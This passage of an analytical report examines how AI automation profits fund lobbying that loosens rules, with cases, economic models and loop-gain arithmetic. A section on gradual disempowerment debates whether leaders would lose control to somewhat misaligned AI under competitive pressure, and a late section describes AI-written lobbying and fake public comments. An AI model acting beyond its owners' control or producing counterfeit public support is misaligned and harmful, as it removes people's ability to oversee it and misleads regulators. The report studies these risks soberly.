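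Changing the rule nationwide would be much harder. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. Congress has not passed it, and earlier versions also failed. Utah's legislators had voted for an office that could waive rules, so the company needed to persuade only that office, and legislators never had to vote on whether a machine may prescribe. An industry looking for exceptions may prefer this route, although a trial with doctors' checks also produces evidence that lobbying wouldn't.

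### When workers win the rules

Limits on automation can reinforce themselves in the same way. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts earn good wages partly because cargo can't move without them. Their union uses that power to win limits on automation, which preserve jobs and so keep the union strong.

In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days. They returned to work after employers offered a raise of about 62% over six years, but the two sides had not yet agreed on automation. Employers wanted more semi-automated cranes, which move containers partly without an operator. In December President-elect Trump publicly sided with the union. In January 2025 the two sides agreed on a contract that runs until 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets employers add semi-automated machines only with protections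 for jobs.

The limits are in a private contract, so they bind the employers without anyone having to pass a law. The dockworkers' main advantage was that they could close the ports, which is what human relevance means. West Coast dockworkers instead used this power in 1960 to get guaranteed pay in exchange for accepting machinery, and their later contracts allowed automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

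Professional licensing can also limit automation, though less visibly. Around a fifth of American workers need a licence to work, and members of the profession often sit on the boards that enforce the rules. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. The state's social workers' association supported the ban. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture applies here as much as it does to Aurora or Waymo. The ban may protect vulnerable patients from bad advice, but it also protects therapists from a cheap competitor, and people who can't afford a therapist may lose the only help available to them.

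### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants or pricing health insurance, to have people who can oversee the system and override it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Digital rights groups and trade unions objected. The EU has now postponed the duties until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay helps AI companies and the firms that automate with their products, but doesn't repeal the duties. The missing standards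 were a real problem, so lobbying doesn't fully explain the delay.

China's government promotes AI much more actively. Its 2025 plan aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Yet reported rulings limit what employers may do to workers replaced by AI. Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone when a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators decided that a company's replacement of a map-data worker with AI was a business choice, not such a change. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about a worker who had refused a large pay cut after AI took over part of the job. Companies can still automate, but unlawful dismissal normally doubles severance. A worker with eight years' service would get sixteen months' pay instead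 of eight, and may ask for the job back. The rulings act more like a charge on replacing workers than a ban, and they don't affect jobs that a firm never fills. Chinese courts don't have to follow one another's decisions, though officials publish cases like these to guide them.

### Rules won, lost and still open

The AI industry's broadest demands failed in Congress, where opponents could organise against them in public. Companies that wanted to automate did better when a governor, a transport agency or a state office was deciding on a single task. In the table, a rule counts as won if the side that sought it got most of what it wanted, whether or not its lobbying was the reason.

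| Rule sought | Who sought it | Likely effect on automation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year halt to state AI laws | Large technology companies, White House advisers | Faster | Lost, July 2025 |
| Preemption in the defence bill | AI developers, House Republican leaders | Probably faster | Lost, December 2025 |
| Weaker Colorado AI Act | xAI, Justice Department | Faster | Won, May 2026 |
| National rules replacing state rules on developers | Obernolte, Trahan, parts of the industry | Small | Open |
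| Antitrust relief for safety work | AI companies | Slower, if it allows joint pauses | Open |
| Human in heavy driverless lorries, California | Teamsters | Slower | Lost, 2023 and 2024 |
| Waiver from the warning-triangle rule | Aurora | Faster | Won temporarily, October 2025 |
| Paid driverless taxis at all hours, San Francisco | Waymo, Cruise | Faster | Won, August 2023; Cruise suspended that October |
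| Driverless taxis in New York State outside New York City | Waymo, Governor Hochul | Faster | Lost, February 2026 |
| AI prescription renewals, Utah | Doctronic | Faster | Won as a trial, January 2026 |
| Federal recognition of AI prescribers | Schweikert | Faster | Stalled |
| Limits on automation at East and Gulf Coast ports | Dockworkers' union | Slower | Won until 2030 |
| Ban on AI therapy, Illinois | Social workers' association | Slower | Won, August 2025 |
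| Delay to the EU's high-risk duties | European companies | Faster | Won until December 2027 or August 2028 |

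## How automation weakens the people who could object

The dockworkers won limits on automation because their strikes delay ships. The fourth link in the loop is the claim that automation removes this kind of power, making each rule an industry wins harder to reverse. But work is only one source of people's power over firms and governments, and AI would affect the other sources differently.

### What people can withhold

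A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the work. While the law required human review of refused claims, the insurer's 60 reviewers could have walked out together and stopped it from refusing any claims. After the repeal, a walkout would have barely disrupted the insurer. AI can weaken a strike even before it replaces anyone, if it can cover most of the work for a few weeks. But partial automation can also strengthen the workers who remain. If a port needs only 30 technicians to keep its cranes running, a strike by those technicians can close the port.

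The US government relies heavily on taxes on pay. In the 2024 fiscal year, about half of federal revenue came from individual income tax, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from corporate income tax. Some individual income tax is paid on investments, but most comes from wages. Workers can't easily threaten to withhold these taxes, because employers deduct them before paying wages. Relying on this revenue gives the government a reason to keep people in work, but that reason could weaken without anyone losing a legal right.

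Rulers also need people to fight and to police. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. If machines did the watching and shooting, a ruler would need fewer people to obey an order to stop a march by force. Armed drones still need many people to build, supply and direct them, so soldiers and police have so far lost little of their power to refuse. This may be the most dangerous power to lose, because a government whose forces never refuse an order can ban strikes and ignore elections.

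Household spending makes up about two-thirds of the US economy, so firms that replace their staff still need customers. But spending depends on income, and Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of US earners did about half of all consumer spending. If wages fell, firms could sell more to the rich, to governments and to one another.

People who lose their jobs keep their vote, their property and their right to sue. Retired Americans can't strike and pay little payroll tax, yet politicians in both parties are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that governments also heed people whose work they don't need. But pensioners live in a country that still needs most of its other citizens to work, and their votes count because officials, judges and police accept election results. Voters also need organisations to tell them what a legislature is doing. Unions do some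 of this, and they pay for it out of members' wages.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI can do most work, companies and states will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. They say powerful organisations look after people who bring them money or can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies, for example, provide free meals because a good engineer can leave for a competitor.

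Drago and Laine expect large firms to replace office staff from the bottom up, a process they call "pyramid replacement". In their example, an AI system in 2030 does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. In their scenario, most firms first hire fewer graduates, then lay off junior staff when a recession or a bad quarter gives them an opportunity. Better systems later take over the managers' work, and in the most speculative stage some boards replace the chief executive too. They accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this process.

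Automation first hurts graduates whom firms never hire, and by Olson's reasoning they are the hardest to organise. Senior staff have more money and better connections, but by the time layoffs reach them, there may be few junior colleagues left to object with them.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than their wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine compare a government living on AI revenue to a rentier state, but think AI would be worse than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its offices and its army. They suggest that the curse may be taking hold if taxes on AI companies come to provide a share of government revenue similar to oil's share in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country (most OECD members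 are rich).

The comparison with oil states is imperfect because those states usually own their oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. A government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies would depend on them much as governments now depend on wage earners. Those companies would gain the influence that wage earners had lost, even without lobbying.

### What oil did to democracy

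In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments tax lightly and spend freely, which reduces demands for a say in how they govern. They also spend more on security forces. And oil wealth doesn't bring the education and specialised jobs that help people to organise.

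In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil income makes countries less democratic, using records going back to 1800. They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show the effect of oil, because the two countries already differed before either found it. When they followed each country over time, rising oil income did not make countries less democratic, and in some tests it seemed to make them more democratic.

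Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's political effect changed partway through the long record. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the industry and collected the money themselves. After that, oil made a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, even in Haber and Menaldo's own data.

The reply is fairly convincing and suggests that the political effect depends on who collects the income, but it mainly concerns how dictatorships survive. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker. When drillers found Norway's first big oil field in 1969, the country had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. It stayed democratic and put much of the money into a public fund, which by 2025 held more than $1.7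 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. In a 2019 study, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most of the countries they examined became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

Venezuela is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. It had held competitive elections for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and it lost its democracy over the next two decades while its economy depended largely on oil.

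The evidence from oil-producing countries is still mostly reassuring for rich democracies, because they would already have courts, parties and a free press when AI revenue arrived, as Norway did with oil. But oil did not make Norwegians unnecessary, which is the worst case for AI. They still staffed the hospitals, served in the army and paid income tax. Norway's experience is evidence that a democracy can handle a large income that doesn't come from its people's work, but no country has tried to remain a democracy when hardly anything depends on that work.

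Fear of rebellion may explain why some oil-rich dictators treat their people well. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each led by one ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion early in his reign, and Eibl and Hertog argue that such threats lead rulers to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last under advanced AI, because rulers could spot rebels early and stop funding the services once they no longer feared rebellion.

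### A state that serves owners

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models the choice between buying people off and repressing them. Its "capitalist state" acts only in the interests of capital owners.

As in Acemoglu's earlier model of taxes and automation, firms give each task to a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. This maximises total output, but further automation reduces workers' share of it. Some workers then get a chance to revolt. Each has only a rough idea of how strong the government is and has to guess how many others will join. Anyone who joins gives up a wage. If enough people join, the owners lose everything, and the reward for taking part is larger if the owners had been earning more.

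Leaving aside any further costs of revolting, the result is a simple formula:

chance that the government survives = (1 / β) × (labour's share / capital's share)

Here β is how rewarding a successful revolt is to a worker, relative to the owners' income. A single firm ignores the risk of revolt because its own decisions barely change it, but owners as a group must take it into account. Their expected income is capital's income multiplied by the chance of keeping it. Capital's income cancels out of this product, leaving total wages divided by β. So if the state can only regulate automation, it serves the owners best by maximizing total wages, which means allowing less automation than firms would choose.

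The state can also reduce the threat of revolt, and so allow more automation, in two ways. It can tax everyone and spend the money on public services, which workers would lose if they revolted. Or it can pay for repression, which costs a fixed share of output and leaves a small chance that a revolt succeeds.

These invented figures show how the better choice can change. Output is $100 in both cases, β is 4, and workers value each dollar of public services at $3. Repression costs $30 and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. The amounts below are what owners can expect to keep, with the government's chance of survival in brackets.

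| What the state does | Labour's share is 50% | Labour's share is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither taxes nor represses | $12.50 (25%) | $5.00 (6%) |
| Taxes and provides services | $22.50 (75%) | $20.10 (47%) |
| Represses | $19.00 (95%) | $47.50 (95%) |

When workers receive half of output, owners do best by paying for services, at a tax rate of 40%. If the workers' share falls to a fifth, the best tax rate rises to 46%, and even then the government falls more than half the time. Repression still costs $30, and the owners have more to protect.

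In this model, a state that redistributes allows less automation than the market would, while a state that represses pushes automation so far past the market's level that total output falls. Owners accept this because they gain more from a larger share than they lose from a smaller total. As capital builds up, the economy ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak, sometimes after a long period of generous services. A stronger threat from workers makes repression more likely, because a weak threat can be bought off with little redistribution. Allowing firms to invent new jobs for people doesn't change the result.

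Acemoglu and colleagues also consider the case where the country starts as a democracy and workers vote for the highest tax the state can collect. Owners compare that tax with the cost of a coup and the repression that would follow it. With the table's figures, owners in an almost fully automated economy would prefer a coup if the democracy could tax more than 33.5% of income. If AI cut the cost of repression from 30% of output to 10%, that threshold would fall to 14.5%.

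Fear of revolt can therefore slow automation even under a government with no sympathy for workers, but it may no longer do so if repression costs little. Rulers have sometimes held back labour-saving technology. The Roman emperor Vespasian is supposed to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns, then refused to use it so that poor labourers could keep earning. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, however, the state responded with repression, while the US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways of compensating miners.

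How far the model applies to a country like the US is much less clear. In the model, owners act together through a state they control, whereas AI companies and their investors have spent millions of dollars opposing one another in elections. The model's workers compare their wages with profits, so doubling both would make them no less likely to revolt, but real people with comfortable lives may have more to lose. The model also assumes that soldiers never refuse to shoot, although repression failed in Leipzig because soldiers refused. Replacing soldiers with AI would make that assumption more realistic, which is a good reason to worry about police and military automation in particular.

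### How much leverage workers have lost

The US labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026) in *A new low for American workers*, to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. But most of that 11-point fall came before today's AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so about 7 of the 11 points had probably been lost a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

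The fall has sped up recently, with a drop of 0.9 points in the second quarter alone. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in November that the past year's decline had been particularly steep. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that he attributed part of the fall to changes in how the statistics divide income between labour and capital. For the rest, he listed three explanations from research: technology, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining power. AI could contribute to all three, but the figures don't show how much it has.

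Employees' share of gross domestic income, a broader measure, has also reached a low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of that income in the third quarter. This year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Their share shrank because profits grew much faster than pay, not because pay fell.

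Employment has changed less. Barr said in September that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market (Campbell, *Barr*, 2026). In the November speech he still saw "relatively little displacement", but also signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

The best-known figures for exposed occupations are more than a year old. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. Pyramid replacement would look like this at the start. But interest rates also rose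 in 2022 and technology firms ended a hiring boom, which would hurt many of the same young people.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), by contrast, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. AI has improved so much since both studies that neither is conclusive evidence of what is happening now.

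On this evidence, American workers have lost a good deal of bargaining power, mostly for reasons that predate modern AI, but they have kept most of the leverage that comes from being needed. Dockworkers could close the ports in 2024, taxes on wages still fund most of the federal government, and Reuters describes a backlash against AI as partly deciding the November elections. The clearest loss so far is among young people looking for a first job in occupations exposed to AI, who already had little leverage.

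### Whether anyone would stay in charge

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI replaced most workers, power over the AI would probably end up with a few people, unless the AI was misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from those of the people it was supposed to serve. Its author can't see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control of AI that did what they wanted. These leaders could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and would be few enough to reach an agreement with one another.

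The richest tenth of US households already hold nearly three-quarters of the wealth, while the bottom half hold about 2%, according to the Federal Reserve's latest survey, as reported by EconoTimes. If wages disappeared and nothing else changed, half of all households would have almost nothing to live on. The post suggests that the state could tax the owners and support everyone else. But a commenter on the post points out that someone who loses their savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. People who lived entirely on transfers would likewise have to trust every future government to keep paying.

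Defenders of the original disempowerment argument reply that the owners and officials could lose power as well. One of them, commenting on the post, notes that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has little say over the money. A ministry's AI might likewise serve the ministry as an institution while the minister just signed the papers. The example is less helpful than it looks because, as another commenter objects, English kings didn't move peacefully into a ceremonial role. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power knowing this.

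Competition is a better reason to doubt that owners would stay in charge. An executive who insists on understanding every decision will be slower than a rival who lets AI decide, and a general who approves every strike may lose to one who doesn't. Some leaders might even give up control knowingly. One defender imagines them settling for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which they no longer control their AI. Each leader who did this would put pressure on the others to do the same, since those who refused might lose power before their caution could benefit them.

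Still, delegating a decision is different from losing power over it. A shareholder who has never visited the factory can vote to dismiss its manager. The owner of an AI system similarly keeps power as long as they can take decisions back without unacceptable losses. If the AI reliably does what its owner wants, handing over more work makes the owner richer, and they can still take decisions back. The competitive argument is strongest where the AI is not quite reliable and owners use it anyway because their rivals do.

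The two sides describe much the same future here, and part of their disagreement is over whether to call it misalignment. The post's author accepts that people might hand control to somewhat misaligned AI under competitive pressure, and calls this a coherent threat. One of the defenders expects safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that companies won't use it, even if researchers know how to build it.

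Power seems more likely to become concentrated in a few people than to be lost by everyone. Concentration requires only that today's unequal ownership continue, while everyone losing power also requires the most powerful people in the world to fail to protect themselves. They could fail, particularly if rival states don't trust each other's promises. The two outcomes might feel much the same to a laid-off claims handler, but they are very different for anyone trying to reverse the loop, because a few powerful people may still change their minds, quarrel with one another or become afraid.

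## When the loop feeds itself and when it stalls

Even if every link in the loop works, the loop can change very little, because its effect depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. The insurer's first $12 million of yearly savings led to another $3.6 million. If that leads to about $1 million more, and so on, the loop amplifies the original gain and then fades. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total keeps growing until companies run out of rules to change or jobs to automate.

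Lock-in depends on whether anyone can undo the result, however quickly it came about. Suppose a new legislature restores human review after the insurer has gone ten years without it. Nobody has trained as a reviewer in that time, and the insurer's system may no longer keep records that a person could check. The change is hard to reverse even though the loop went round only once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an extreme version, "irreversible entanglement", in which markets and essential infrastructure would risk collapse without AI and people have lost the skills to take over. A runaway loop, by contrast, could end at the next election if voters still have the power to stop it.

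### How much comes back

Loop gain, g, is the extra automation profit that one dollar of automation profit produces after one trip round the loop:

g = s × r

Let g = s × r, where s is the share of extra profit that companies spend on politics and r is the extra automation profit that each dollar of that spending brings in. If g is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and together they multiply the original gain by 1 / (1 − g). If g is 1 or more, the total grows until something stops it. Nobody has measured r for AI, so the figures below only illustrate the arithmetic.

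The insurer spent a sixtieth of its savings on lobbying and gained $18 a year for each dollar spent, so g was 0.3. If it found an equally good opportunity after each gain, its savings would eventually reach about $17.1 million a year instead of $12 million. If nine other insurers spent as much and lost, g for the ten together would be 0.03.

For the AI industry, s might be about 0.2%, since its recorded donations and lobbying come to roughly that share of its 2026 revenue. But profit is smaller than revenue, and if it were a fifth of revenue, the same spending would be 1% of profit. The table combines both percentages with three returns per dollar drawn from research on lobbying. The lowest, about $2, is a little below Kang's average for energy companies, and the other two, $32 and $220, are estimates for the 2004 tax holiday.

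| Return per dollar (r) | g if s is 0.2% | g if s is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| $32 | 0.064 | 0.32 |
| $220 | 0.44 | 2.2 (runs away) |

At 0.2%, even the $220 return multiplies the original gain by only about 1.8. The loop would run away at a return of $500 per dollar, compared with $100 at 1%. Whether it runs away can therefore depend on an accounting choice, which is a good reason not to trust any single value of g.

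The $220 return is also the least suitable of the three. It is the average for a campaign that succeeded, and it came from lower tax on foreign profits, which had little to do with automation. r should be lower than the total return on lobbying because it counts only automation profit.

### Why the next dollar earns less

A company will usually go after the most valuable rules first. Once human review is gone, the insurer's next target might be a reporting requirement that costs it $100,000 a year. The insurer also has fewer people left to replace. Within a single campaign, more money stops helping once the committee chair has agreed. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that bigger campaigns tend to provoke bigger opposition.

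The feedback can look more alarming when a rule change lasts for years. Over ten years, the repeal earns the insurer $180 for each dollar of lobbying. If the insurer could spend a sixtieth of its profit on an equally profitable repeal every year, g would be 3. But each time it would need to find another rule whose repeal was worth $3.6 million a year, and an insurance code contains a limited number of those.

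Very high returns on lobbying also shouldn't last. If the next dollar earned $500, a company would borrow that dollar today instead of waiting for automation to supply it. If companies keep spending until another dollar brings back only a dollar, as Kang assumes, r is 1 and g is at most s.

### A tipping point

Loop gain doesn't account for how automation affects the people who might resist it. A second illustration, also with invented numbers, includes this effect. Let A be the share of valuable work that firms can get done without people, from 0 to 1. If the industry's push for more automation grows in proportion to A, because its profits do, then the push is pA, where p is the strength of its lobbying.

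Grievance also grows with A, because more people have lost work, and its strength is qA. But aggrieved people need leverage if anyone is to heed them. Assume that their leverage falls in a straight line, from 1 when machines do none of the work to v when machines do all of it. The number v stands for the leverage people keep without work, such as votes and legal rights. Subtracting the resistance from the push gives the net political pressure for more automation:

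pressure = A × [p − q × (1 − (1 − v) × A)]

If the pressure is negative, politics holds automation back. It turns positive at the tipping point, A*:

A* = (1 − p/q) / (1 − v)

Suppose p is 1, q is 4 and v is 0. When machines do a fifth of the work, the push is 0.2 and the resistance is 0.64. When they do three-quarters, both are 0.75. When they do nine-tenths, the push is 0.9 and the resistance is only 0.36, although more people have a grievance than at any lower level of automation.

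The resistance's lead is largest halfway to the tipping point, when machines do 37.5% of the work, and shrinks after that. On these assumptions, a strong early backlash is poor evidence that there will be one later.

A little leverage that doesn't depend on work makes a large difference. If v is 0.1, the tipping point rises from 0.75 to 0.83. If v is 0.3, the country never reaches it, because the resistance (1.2) exceeds the push (1) even with every job automated.

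| Lobbying relative to grievance (p/q) | Tipping point if v is 0 | If v is 0.1 | If v is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.97 | Never reached |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 | Never reached |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The tipping point disappears whenever v is greater than p/q. If v is only 0.1, halving the industry's strength from 0.25 to 0.125 delays the tipping point but doesn't remove it. The outcome depends most on whether votes and rights still bind governments and firms that no longer need people's labour. The political strength of American pensioners suggests that v is above zero, but nobody knows how far above.

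The straight lines are a simplification, since partial automation can strengthen the remaining workers. The formula also covers only political pressure. That pressure works against automation below the tipping point, so lobbying alone could not move a country past it. Cheap AI could, because firms can automate many tasks without a change in the law.

### How power and profit interact in published models

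Zingales describes his vicious circle in words and doesn't estimate how much each round strengthens the next. A firm with market power has more money to spend on politics and more reason to spend it, since a government could take its profits away. The incentive is strongest where one firm can take the whole market, because a small political advantage may decide which firm that is.

Citigroup's merger with the insurer Travelers is one of Zingales's examples. The law prohibited such mergers in 1998, but Travelers' chief executive said talks with officials had convinced him it would "not be a problem". The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, worked to persuade fellow Democrats to change the law. Rubin left office in July 1999, the day after the House passed its version of the change, and joined Citigroup that October for $15 million a year. Zingales doesn't think such influence has to be permanent.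 He credits four decades of reforms with restoring the balance between American firms and the state after the late 1800s.

*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) presents a formal model in which the loop has a limit. Two firms compete under a self-interested policymaker, who can set a technical standard that only the leading firm can meet. The leader then has the market to itself and gives the policymaker a share of the extra profit. Its technical lead thus brings it political protection, which increases its profit.

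This works until the leader is so far ahead that it hardly needs protection. The policymaker can then charge very little for protection, so she withdraws it and hopes the weaker firm will catch up. The leader anticipates this and stops investing just before it reaches that point. Callander and colleagues show that the market settles there, with a protected monopoly and outdated technology. The technology is never better, and is usually worse, than it would be if the policymaker always protected the leader.

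If a firm that is shut out for long enough leaves the market for good, the policymaker can no longer threaten to bring back competition, so the leader invests more than it would in an ordinary monopoly or with a competitor. The market still ends up as a monopoly. An AI licence that only the largest laboratories could afford would resemble the standard in this model. But Congress has hundreds of policymakers who can't easily act as one, and the leading laboratories have more than one serious rival.

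There is evidence of a similar pattern in Italian records. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) counts a firm as politically connected if it employs a local politician, which Italian law allows while the politician is in office. In an average industry, only about 4.5% of firms were connected, but connected firms accounted for a third of employment. Market leaders employed more politicians for their size than their direct competitors did, and produced fewer patents.

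Large firms might simply attract politicians, so the researchers also compared firms connected to parties that narrowly won local elections with firms connected to parties that narrowly lost. Firms connected to the winners grew more in size but not in productivity. *Connecting to power*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that across the whole economy, connections raised output by 1.2% by helping firms through red tape, but cut the present value of output by 3% by discouraging innovation and new competitors.

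If AI followed either pattern, political success would make the leading companies richer while slowing the technology they sell. That would hurt their customers and competitors, but it would also weaken the link from rules to automation, because employers don't replace staff with software that has become expensive or stopped improving.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, ask what happens when citizens gain formal power, such as the vote. In their model, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete for control each period. The elite's power comes from what it spends on politics. Citizens can spend too, and they also get some power from democracy and from occasional success in organising. The group with more power sets the economic rules for that period and chooses the political system for the next.

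When democracy gives citizens an advantage, the elite spends more to offset it. In some cases the extra spending fully cancels the advantage, and the economic rules are as likely to favour the elite as they were before democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is the US South after the Civil War, where former slaves gained the vote but landowners used disenfranchisement, intimidation and violence to keep a system of large plantations and cheap labour.

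This complicates the tipping point, where p and v were separate numbers. If people's leverage rises a little, the industry may lobby harder to offset it. The recent growth in AI lobbying fits this idea, since POGO notes that it came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. But the offset has a limit, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's model democracy can become permanent once it is strong enough, and an elite with less to gain from controlling the rules is less likely to control them. A small increase in citizens' rights could therefore be fully offset in conditions where a large one would last.

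Some newer models estimate when humans would lose control, but the estimates depend heavily on assumed numbers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* places the point of no return 40–50 years away if institutions lose their capacity slowly, 15–20 years away in its middle case, and 8–12 years away if they lose it quickly. It treats finding a threshold in all three cases as evidence that the threshold is real. But all three cases use the same equations and assume that capacity erodes, so they test when the threshold arrives, not whether there is one.

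In a simulation posted on an internet forum in 2026, the chance to intervene closed around 2027. The simulation multiplied the strength of new laws by the share that industry influence had not eroded, and based that erosion on the growth of lobbying budgets. Those budgets don't measure how much lobbying weakens laws, so the most important parameter had no real calibration. The author also set the crisis threshold at a 60% share of power for AI laboratories without deriving that figure from anything.

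### What slows the loop

Free riding keeps political spending low. If ending human review would benefit ten insurers equally, an insurer that lobbies for it alone gets only a tenth of the benefit. It stops spending when another dollar would bring it only a dollar back, even though that dollar would earn the ten insurers $10 in total. A trade association or super PAC can solve this by collecting from all of them, so an industry's political spending could jump when it organises, even if its profits don't change.

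Mergers could have the same effect, because a bigger company keeps more of the gains from lobbying. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti found that mergers were associated with more lobbying in the US between 1999 and 2017. Their model also allows mergers to reduce lobbying, and companies growing for other reasons might both merge and lobby more.

Firms in competitive markets have no unusual profits to spend on lobbying, according to ProMarket's summary of an argument by Zingales, who helps edit the blog. If rival insurers also automate and cut their premiums, policyholders receive most of the savings. If they receive 80%, a loop gain of 0.44 falls to about 0.09.

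This doesn't slow automation itself, because an insurer that keeps its reviewers on principle may lose customers to one that replaces them. Competition among insurers can also move the profit to their AI suppliers. If there are only a few suppliers, they may keep enough of it to pay for the lobbying themselves.

Rival interests also slow the loop. AI developers have funded opposite sides of elections, and a licence that suited the largest of them would raise the insurer's costs.

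Backlash, which candidates and data-centre developers faced in November 2026, also slows the loop. It is probably the strongest check at present, but the tipping-point model suggests it may be the least durable, because it depends on people having enough leverage to act on their anger.

### Rivalry between states

A government that fears falling behind another country may favour automation without any lobbying. In the tipping-point model, this fear works like an increase in p. If the fear doubled p/q from 0.25 to 0.5, a country where v is 0.3 would gain a tipping point at 0.71. Lobbyists can also use the fear to present a rule that suits their clients as a matter of national security.

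Competition also makes automation harder to resist. *The AI Layoff Trap* warns that if one country taxed automation, firms might automate abroad instead. Insurance claims are easy to move because they are data, so a state that forced its insurers to keep reviewers could lose both the business and the jobs. Port cranes can't move, which is one reason dockworkers have done better. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure at every level of decision-making, and they expect those who resist replacing people to eventually lose out to those who don't.

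This argument can be overused. Countries have kept different labour laws and tax rates for generations without losing all their industry, and a large market like the US can require foreign companies that sell there to follow its rules. Rivalry matters most where a small delay could be decisive, as in weapons or surveillance.

Surveillance has its own loop, with the state as the customer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how autocratic governments pay AI companies for tools of political control. The companies use the money and data from these sales to build better tools, which create more demand, including from governments abroad. This loop does not require lobbying. According to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), *Automation and Repression* finds that automation and repression are complements, so more of one makes the other more attractive. Surveillance tools would strengthen this effect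 if they also made repression cheaper.

### When AI does the lobbying

Much of a lobbyist's work is reading bills, working out whom they affect and writing to officials. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) showed that an early OpenAI model could do a small part of this, judging whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and explaining why. The paper also predicted that firms would have an incentive to use less and less human oversight. Today's models are far more capable and can do long tasks on their own.

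Cheaper lobbying doesn't automatically raise loop gain. If AI cut the cost of the insurer's campaign from $200,000 to $10,000, the return per dollar would be 20 times as high, but the insurer would spend a twentieth as much of its profit, so g would still be 0.3. Loop gain rises when cheaper campaigns make it worth fighting rules that used to be too small to bother with. Raising the chance of removing a $100,000-a-year requirement by ten percentage points is worth $10,000 a year, which is too little to justify a $200,000 campaign but easily enough to justify a $5,000 one. Thousands of minor rules could become targets, and few of them would attract public attention.

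AI can also produce what looks like public support. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites a large study in which a single AI-written message moved people's views on policy by about six percentage points. Agencies that ask the public to comment on proposed rules are also vulnerable to fake comments. An earlier flood of them to the Federal Communications Commission was easier to spot because the comments followed a template and only swapped synonyms. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned that AI-written comments would be harder to identify as coordinated, and that many US agencies assumed comments were genuine without checking.

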